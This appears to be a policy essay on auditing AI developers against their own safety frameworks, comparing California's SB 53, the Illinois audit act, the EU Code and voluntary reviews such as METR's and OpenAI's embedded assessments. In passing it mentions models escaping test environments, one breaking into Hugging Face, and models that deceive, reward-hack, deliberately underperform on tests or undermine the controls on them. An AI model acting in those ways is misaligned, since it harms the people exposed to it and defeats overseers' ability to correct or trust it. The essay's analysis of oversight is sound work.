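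The Code reduces the room for bias but does not remove it. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory, when it regularly assesses its framework, to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. A threshold that suits today's model but will be useless within that period should therefore prompt questions. But the company still decides how much risk to accept, and the people exposed to that risk have no part in the decision. ISAE 3000 treats an audit as more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users helped to select the criteria.

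Understandability needs little discussion in California, where anyone can read the framework, but if a threshold were redacted, readers could not interpret a finding that a model had not reached it. In Europe, the audit's audience matters more. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor's criteria to be available to the intended users, who can be a limited group, so an audit against the full text of a signatory's framework could serve the AI Office. If the audit were also meant for the public, the company would have to publish the relevant commitments or let the auditor include them in the audit report.

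### One cyberattack threshold in three wordings

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can attack computer networks. It builds a simulated company network and gives the model 60 attempts to take control of it without human help. The model succeeds in 30. The company's framework requires extra safeguards before it releases any "high-risk" model, and might define that term in one of these ways:

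- **Vague:** "A model is high-risk if it gives significant help with serious cyberattacks."
- **Measurable but lenient:** "A model is high-risk if it takes control of our test network in at least 54 of 60 attempts."
- **Measurable and justified:** "A model is high-risk if, with its refusals removed, it takes control of our test network in any of 60 attempts. Attackers can cheaply try again. With a 5% chance of success each time, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A model with that success rate would fail all 60 of our attempts less than 5% of the time."

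Under the vague definition, the company might decide that the model is not high-risk because nobody was defending the test network. An auditor would collect the test results, the meeting minutes and any expert advice, and would interview the people who made the decision. This evidence could establish that the company considered the results and reached a conclusion, but not whether the help was "significant". One auditor might hire a security specialist who thinks that taking over even an undefended network is significant, while another might accept the company's reasoning. The public would learn from a clean opinion only that the company had made a judgement that the auditor did not find unreasonable. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor should have rejected this criterion at the start.

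The lenient definition makes the audit much easier. The auditor would check the logs of all 60 attempts, confirm that the company had not discarded any successful ones, and count the successes. Because 30 is less than 54, any competent auditor would find that the company could release the model without extra safeguards. But an attacker who used the model on five similar networks, with an even chance of success each time, would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one. A clean opinion would be accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that the model posed little danger would be badly wrong. This criterion is about as reliable as a criterion can be, but it is not relevant and probably not neutral.

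With the justified definition, the auditor would check the same logs, confirm that the company had removed the refusals, and test the reasoning. The arithmetic is correct. At a 5% success rate, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 60 attempts would all fail about 4.6% of the time. These calculations assume that one attempt does not affect the next, so a statistician should check whether the model kept failing for the same reason. A security specialist should judge whether the test network resembles real ones.

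Two auditors would agree that a model with 30 successes was high-risk, even if they disagreed about how realistic the network was. The public would learn from a clean opinion that the company had recognised the danger and applied the promised safeguards before release. If a later model failed all 60 attempts, readers could reasonably think its success rate on this network was below 5%. They would still not know how it would perform against a weaker network, or whether the promised safeguards were strong enough.

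The lenient definition would satisfy SB 53, and the vague one might. The Code requires measurable thresholds, which rules out the vague definition. It does not rule out a threshold of 54 successes, but the company would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that succeeded 53 times needed no extra safeguards.

### SOC 2 reports

Other industries also let companies write part of the standard they are audited against. A company that stores data for other businesses often gives them a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's report on its controls over security and related matters. The company describes its own system and designs its own controls, so one company might review employees' access to customer data every month and another every quarter.

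However, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria that these controls have to meet. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed to meet the criteria and, in a "type 2" report, on whether they worked over a period of months. A company whose rule was to review access every five years could follow that rule perfectly and still fail to meet the criteria. An audit of adherence to a safety framework has no equivalent step in which the auditor checks the framework itself against outside criteria.

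Companies choose which categories a SOC 2 audit covers besides security, so a clean report may not include anything about how reliably a service stays available, for example. Customers usually receive the reports in confidence, which makes it hard for researchers to find out whether companies with clean reports suffer fewer breaches. SOC 2 is therefore better evidence that auditors can work with company-designed controls than that such audits prevent harm.

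Accountants also have criteria for judging whether a company's description of its controls is fair. Under one set, which ICAEW adapts for audits against a code of behaviour, the description must not "omit or distort" relevant information. An auditor could apply this to a safety framework that promises expert testing "where appropriate". If the company's internal manual exempted every model trained for government customers, the framework would omit relevant information, even though the company had followed its wording.

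### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The law often states their duties in open terms such as "promptly" or "easily accessible", for which the platforms supply working definitions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the auditor finds that the platform meets its benchmark but has doubts about the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

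Nineteen companies published the first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel read most of them and concluded in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the auditors had largely avoided interpreting the law. The accounting firm EY had agreed with Meta not to provide legal interpretations. In its Facebook audit, EY copied out each legal duty as the criterion and added Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

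Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors at EY and KPMG examined the same duties at Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Under one of these duties, platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who entered a false date of birth would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors reported that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the platform identifies minors, but published no accuracy figures. Meta and YouTube both passed. TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted they could not obtain enough evidence. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests, but the public could not have learned from these opinions which platform was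 best at identifying children.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found similar differences in how platforms interpreted the rule that users must be able to change their recommendation settings easily. Pinterest described an option that users could reach with one click from a pop-up. Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users, a definition that even a setting ten menus deep would meet. TikTok's definition was redacted. The institute thought YouTube's auditors had tested compliance with this rule most robustly, because they compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. Solarova and colleagues thought less of this testing because the auditors did not report how much the recommendations had changed.

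X used a different kind of auditor, FTI Consulting, which applied readability tests to the platform's terms and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. EY had drawn no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, citing the European Commission's investigations, but FTI drew conclusions even where the Commission was investigating X. FTI also found more violations, but X may simply have complied less than the other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, so one audit cannot prove that a more independent method finds more problems. It does show that the other auditors could have done more under the same rules.

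Holznagel argues that the Digital Services Act itself is the real criterion and that an auditor should reject a platform's definition if it misreads the law. This works well for online platforms, because an auditor who rejects Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" can go back to the act and ask what those words require. It would work less well for SB 53, which sets no acceptable level of risk for an auditor to apply instead if they think 54 successes out of 60 is a reckless threshold. The Code is closer to the Digital Services Act in this respect, because its requirement that measures be "appropriate" exists independently of the company's framework.

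One clear benefit of the audits was that they made some of the platforms' internal definitions public, so critics could argue about whether seven violations in a year was too many. An AI audit that disclosed the thresholds behind a vague framework would be worth having for that reason alone.

### Management-based regulation

SB 53 is the kind of rule that Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Such a rule requires each company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, rather than prescribing a technology or setting a limit on harm. Food processors, for instance, have to identify where contamination could occur and decide how to monitor those points. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ widely and the government has difficulty measuring the results it wants. Both conditions hold for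 frontier AI.

There is some evidence that planning requirements can reduce harm. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere and found that the ones subject to planning rules reduced their toxic releases by more and did more to prevent pollution at its source. This result is encouraging for SB 53 because the factories, like AI developers, wrote their own plans.

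However, the factories had to report their releases to a national inventory every year, so officials and neighbours could see whether pollution was falling. Similarly, when the US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write hazard plans in 1996, it also set limits on salmonella contamination that plants had to meet however good their plans were.

AI developers have no comparable figure to report. A year without an engineered epidemic is little evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one would usually not cause an epidemic either. Near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, are more frequent and could provide some of the missing evidence, but SB 53 does not require companies to report most of them. Auditors and officials therefore have to judge a developer's plan mainly by its reasoning and its tests, so weak criteria are a more serious problem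 for AI developers than for chemical factories.

### What a clean opinion is worth

An argument for auditing developers against their own frameworks is that audits make it harder to pretend to be careful. Without an audit, a company can announce that it monitors its models around the clock and then switch off the monitoring to save money. An audited company has to keep the monitoring on, admit the lapse, or deceive an auditor who asks for the logs. Deceiving the auditor would involve more people and leave more evidence than publishing an untrue sentence on a website.

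In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) add that reviews can change behaviour before the reviewer finds anything. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and other work in which employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers. They also note that some AI companies decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at their competitors. If an independent reviewer confirmed that a rival was keeping its safeguards in place, a company would have less reason to drop its own.

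The research on employees comes from other settings, but the basic argument is consistent with known lapses at AI companies. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records in 2024 would have found the evaluation that finished three days late. An auditor might not have reported OpenAI's failure to run its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, since that would have depended on whether the framework promised such monitoring for that model. Audits catch only breaches of promises that can be checked, and developers have reasons to make fewer such promises. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews of very vague commitments could become "mere box-ticking exercises".

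Giving auditors more access would not solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks, in which auditors use the developer's ordinary programming interface and see some non-public information. At the next level, auditors would spend months at the company, interview staff, read unredacted safety cases and examine models with all safeguards removed. They could be far more confident that the company had kept a promise. But if the promise was to treat models as high-risk at 54 successes, they would only be more confident that a model with 30 successes fell below that threshold. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for a high-assurance audit are also unsuitable for one offering less assurance.

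The case against these audits is that the public will misunderstand them. Accountants have long worried about an "expectation gap" between what an audit covers and what readers think it covers. Few people who see the headline "Independent auditor clears AI company" will ask who wrote the criteria. If the framework is weak, the audit makes a safety claim more credible even though the auditor never examined that claim. The company may then be under less pressure to improve than if nobody had audited it. It could also tell regulators, accurately, that an independent firm had found no violations.

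This danger is real, but it depends heavily on how the auditor writes the report. Consider two conclusions about the model in the earlier example:

- "The company complied with its safety framework."
- "The company's framework allows it to release a model without extra safeguards unless the model takes over a test network in at least 54 of 60 attempts. This model succeeded in 30, and the company released it without extra safeguards. This complied with the framework. We did not assess whether the threshold is safe."

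Both are clean opinions on the same evidence. A journalist could easily report the first as a finding of safety, but would be more likely to report the second as a scandal. The objection is therefore strong against short opinions that leave out the criteria, and much weaker against audits that print them. ISAE 3000 lends some support to this distinction, since it requires auditors to consider whether readers might misunderstand a report whose wording the law prescribes, and to refuse the work if no explanation could prevent the misunderstanding.

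Quoting a commitment in the audit report does not help readers if the commitment is vague. They would learn nothing from a report that quoted the company's promise to watch for "significant help with serious cyberattacks" and then found compliance. For commitments like that, an auditor should decline to reach a conclusion and explain why, while still giving an opinion on the commitments it could check. Homewood and colleagues suggest something similar, asking reviewers to identify each commitment that the company needs to define more precisely. A framework with 40 commitments might then receive a clean opinion on 25 and no opinion on 15, and the public could see which 15 were too vague to audit.

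The company would then have to supply the missing definitions, because an auditor who wrote them would later check its own work. The XRB guidance does allow an auditor to help write down criteria that a company already uses but has not documented. For example, if OpenAI's staff have an unwritten rule for what counts as "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, an auditor could help them record it. If they have no such rule, the auditor should report that.

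## Who audits frameworks, and what they have found

California does not require audits of frameworks, but an earlier version of SB 53, recorded by CalMatters, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its safety protocol and described any substantial noncompliance during the previous year. Within 30 days, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary that fairly presented the outcome. That version exempted the summary from the public records law, so the public might never have seen it.

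Legislators deleted the audit clause while the bill still required "specific detail", which they later softened to "approaches". The earlier text would therefore have given an auditor both a detailed document and a duty to check it, which no state law now does.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois revived the idea in 2026. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says senators amended the audit provisions to address concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could act as auditor, what the audit should include and how companies could protect proprietary information. *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill's history on the tracking service LegiScan, lists no later amendment in the House, which passed the bill 110 to 0. The Senate's version, published by the Illinois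 General Assembly, should therefore match the text the governor signed.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who started that month would have little conduct to examine. The act does not state what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish.

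The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists, even if the partner who signs the report is not one.

A company cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make payment depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but a firm could argue that a consulting contract does not. It could then earn $20 million a year advising a developer on security and another $2 million auditing that security. Professional rules might prevent this, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, that phrase usually means the standards for auditing financial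 statements. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent, so auditors and developers may disagree about which professional rules apply.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. California gives auditors no such right. However, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for a document describing how model weights could be stolen, but they also make the audit harder to check, because an auditor who cannot keep notes has little evidence to show a second auditor. And because the act refers to "materials", a company could argue that the auditor has no right to run a model or question its staff. The auditor could reasonably reply that documents alone cannot establish some facts, such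 as whether a promised filter was actually switched on.

Suppose a company has promised outside biologists four weeks with each new model. It releases six models in a year and keeps the promise for all but one, which the biologists get for only three weeks. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied". The act does not define the phrase, and many auditors would probably answer yes. But the report must also describe and explain any material deviation and give the company's rationale. If the auditor considers the lost week material, readers will learn about it despite the favourable overall conclusion, including whether the cause was a flooded laboratory or an earlier launch date. If the auditor considers it immaterial, the report can leave it out.

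The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out the work and given them the authority to do it. For example, if a company put a junior product manager in charge of its framework, the auditor would have to consider whether that person had enough authority for the job.

The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and kinds of information they used. Readers need that description to judge how thorough the audit was, because the act does not set a minimum amount of work. An auditor who read documents for three weeks and one who interviewed engineers for six months could both conclude that a company had substantially complied.

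Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The company writes the summary, whereas California's deleted clause would have made the auditor responsible for it. The company also chooses what to redact, on the same grounds that apply to its framework, and must describe and justify the redactions.

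Even officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version "with redactions". But the act exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators must have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through subpoenas or voluntary disclosure. The company must keep the full report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward.

A company can be penalized for skipping the audit but not for receiving a critical one, though a critical audit could supply evidence for a penalty. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. Its clients would not welcome that, but it would be a large part of the audit's value to the state. California's Attorney General has to learn of a missing week of testing from an employee or a subpoena, while Illinois's might read about it in a report the company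 had to send. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before 2028. A company could use the trial to fix its testing, or to find and delete the promises it had been breaking.

### What the Illinois audit reaches

The audit clause covers only "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, although both law firms describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, could also mislead readers by calling Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, because the auditor examines the company's compliance and has no duty to test a model.

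Besides the ten required topics, the framework section includes rules on yearly review, transparency reports, redactions and false statements. An auditor would therefore have to consider whether a company was entitled to redact a threshold, which nobody routinely checks in California. But the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could confirm that the company had followed its own incident plan without asking whether it had told the state about the incident.

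The audit clearly covers whether the framework contains everything the statute lists, since the auditor must compare the two. The section also requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, so the auditor must check whether the company kept its own commitments. If the framework defines a high-risk model as one that takes over a test network in at least 54 of 60 attempts, the auditor has to find out how many times each model succeeded and what the company did next.

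The text requires the report to assess internal controls as a separate item, which would be unnecessary if controls were the audit's whole subject. This weakens any argument a company might make that the audit covers only its systems for ensuring compliance, and not every decision about every model.

It is harder to audit a company against thresholds that it keeps out of its framework. Suppose the published framework promises only that experts will decide whether a model is high-risk, while an internal manual sets the limit at 20 successes. The company then releases, without extra safeguards, a model that succeeded 30 times. The auditor could see the manual, but violating it does not necessarily breach the framework. However, the auditor also assesses internal controls, and could report the company's failure to follow its own manual as a weakness in them.

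The audit does not generally assess whether a framework is adequate. An auditor who thought that 54 successes was a reckless threshold could not find a violation on that ground, and the recommendations the act asks for concern how to ensure compliance. Two provisions might let an auditor question adequacy in limited cases. A developer must update its framework "as appropriate", so an auditor might argue that it should have replaced a test that every new model passes. A developer also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if it had announced that a model could not attack real networks, the auditor would have to compare that announcement with the 30 successes. Both arguments depend on unusual facts, and a cautious auditor may not want to make them.

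### The Code's yearly self-assessment

Signatories to the EU Code assess the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them each year, and do not have to hire an outside auditor. A company with the 54-success threshold would have to check whether it had applied the threshold to every model and whether such a high number was appropriate for the danger. The Illinois act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold is appropriate.

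The Code requires each signatory to make someone responsible for internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance that its risk management is adequate. This is meant to give the people who judge adequacy some distance from the people who build the models. A company might give the job to its head of internal audit, who would report to the board. She would know the company's systems better than an external auditor could and would be there all year. But the company pays her salary, and the board may be eager for the release she is questioning.

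The words "as appropriate" let the company decide whether to use an outside auditor. It could reasonably do without one in a year when it released nothing new, but that choice would be harder to defend after a serious incident or if its internal auditors had never worked with frontier models. The Code's separate rule on independent evaluation does not fill this gap, because those evaluators test a model. An evaluator could spend 20 days measuring how much a model helps novices plan biological experiments without learning whether the company had followed the rest of its framework.

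The main outside check on these assessments is the AI Office, which has to rely on its own staff and the experts it appoints.

| | California's deleted clause | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the framework | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | The company, with external assurance "as appropriate" |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2030 | Yearly from 2028 | At least every 12 months |
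| Adherence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy | No | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Who would see the result | Attorney General, in summary | Public and officials, with redactions | The company; the AI Office can ask for evidence |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No company has yet had to undergo the Illinois audit, so the best evidence of what outsiders can find comes from voluntary reviews. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published several, mostly about Anthropic. These reviews examine the company's arguments that risk is low, so they are closer to testing adequacy than adherence to the framework.

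In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

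These conclusions are compatible, just as an engineer may think a bridge will probably stand but find that the calculations do not prove it. METR's standard was whether the report's evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment confidently. No statute sets that standard, and Anthropic could have kept every promise in its safety framework without meeting it. The standard is also somewhat loose, because "confidently" has no agreed meaning. One reviewer might accept a one-in-ten chance of error and pass a report that another, who wanted one in a thousand, would fail.

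METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the 3 March version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It considered whether Anthropic had provided adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous. On the first question, it found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Both questions are sensible ones to ask of almost any company's risk report, though two reviewers might answer them differently.

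The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

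METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same Risk Report, on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

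Among these reviews, that finding comes closest to an audit against a developer's own criteria, and it shows how hard such an audit can be. An auditor checking adherence would want to know whether the models had crossed the threshold, but METR, with far more information than the public, could say only that they might have. Another reviewer with the same data might have leaned toward the opposite conclusion. The threshold would be more useful to auditors if Anthropic stated in advance what evidence would show that a model had crossed it.

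Access also did not guarantee that METR could explain its conclusions. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. This requires a lot of trust, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

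METR tried a different approach earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their organisations. The companies approved which non-public information METR disclosed. A common assessment like this could make it easier to compare companies with different frameworks, because the reviewer asks each company similar questions.

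### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess whether models and training methods were aligned. Their role would include the work of an adherence auditor, more than a year before Illinois requires one.

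Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead let evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

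Whether redactions are in fact "narrow" will need checking. METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for the November study of AI research, and the company used it extensively. An agreement that protects confidential information may not make clear whether a company can remove only a few trade secrets or most of the important evidence. Readers can tell which it removed only if the reviewer is allowed to describe what is missing, as METR was.

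OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope of each project, working in a secure area on site, resolving disputes, and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

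Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes it as essential that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to share a set of logs, for example, this right should let Apollo tell readers that its conclusions did not take those logs into account.

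Transluce's project is shorter and narrower. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

| Reviewer | Company | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
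| METR, October review | Anthropic | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR, embedded team | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks, reviewing alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

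OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised the choice of assessors and welcomed a programme that nobody had forced on the company. He noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

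As with other voluntary commitments, OpenAI could narrow Altman's promise without breaking any law, as long as the promise was not in the company's legal framework.

Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's is an audit of whether OpenAI follows its Frontier Governance Framework, though their findings could help someone conduct one. If Transluce concluded that OpenAI's tests routinely missed deception, an auditor would have good reason to question any promise that relied on those tests. An audit would still require someone to check the framework commitment by commitment, and the embedded assessors at OpenAI have more limited assignments.

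### Independence, supply and cost

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

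The complaint about authority is the strongest of these. A bank cannot dismiss a supervisor whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic set up METR's access voluntarily and could presumably end it. METR therefore has some reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. Still, its published record suggests that its reviews are of some use. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate when Anthropic could have blocked publication, and in November it told readers how much the company had redacted. But these examples do not show how METR would behave in a dispute serious enough to threaten a release.

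The Illinois act would deal with only part of this. Its ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but not one whose staff shared an office building or a home with the developer's engineers. The auditor would have to disclose conflicts of interest, so readers could take them into account. The developer would still choose its auditor each year and could replace a strict one.

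Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than making them independent. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, has a team inside the company, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and ran the study of four companies. If five developers each needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 people in total who understood frontier models well enough to challenge the engineers who build them. Many such people already work for the developers, so hiring them as auditors creates new conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include cooling-off periods, but a long one would further shrink the pool of reviewers.

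Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more auditors, and the Illinois rule on competence seems written with them in mind, since it accepts experience of contracting with specialists. They would be well suited to checking dates, approvals and access logs, but may be less able to tell whether a model deliberately performed badly on a test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

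Cost is probably a weaker objection to audits for the companies these laws cover. If an audit occupied six specialists for a year at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $3 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI. The time that the company's own engineers spent answering questions might cost more, especially just before a release. Outside reviewers also give attackers more accounts to break into. Homewood and colleagues, whose proposal for compliance reviews closely resembles the Illinois audit, accept that reviews create costs and security risks, and suggest borrowing precautions from other industries.

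A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most important claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, agrees that outside evaluators could play valuable roles but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model might score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass that test.

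Her argument applies most strongly to audits of adequacy, since nobody can give a confident opinion on whether a company has made loss of control sufficiently unlikely if researchers do not agree on how to measure that risk. Cotra proposes making the evidence public, because the field cannot develop standards if it must rely on the private judgement of a few reviewers. For example, other researchers could not examine most of the best evidence in METR's November study, so they could neither correct METR's interpretation of it nor learn from it.

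### AB 1 and other proposals

In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53 to introduce a form of mandatory audit in California.

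Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. This would answer part of Gyges' objection, since a company could not choose a friendly reviewer or send away a hostile one. The bill would define a large developer by its spending, covering companies that put more than $100 million a year into frontier AI research and development. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises several other changes:

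- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, under a wider definition that covers the summer's loss-of-control incidents, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.
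- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

The duty to assess models before internal use would let an evaluator check more than what the company chose to promise about such use. The evaluator could ask for the assessment and compare its date with the day staff first used the model.

The bill's sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed it. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and says it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, matching Europe's, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. He expects it to need technical corrections, and legislators could change it considerably, as they did SB 53.

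State-assigned evaluators would still need to know how thorough to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance that a law could use to specify this. A law could require the second level, for instance, which involves months of work inside the company. Neither the Illinois act nor Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 specifies a level of assurance. Legislators could add one in a single sentence, and doing so would stop a company from satisfying the law with a brief review of its documents.

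Choosing criteria is harder. Bauer-Kahan describes AB 1 as adding "substantive requirements" to SB 53, but she does not mention a maximum acceptable level of risk in her summary. If the final act does not set one, an evaluator could confirm that a company assessed its model on time and reported every incident within a day, but would have little more legal basis than an Illinois auditor for rejecting a threshold of 54 successes out of 60.
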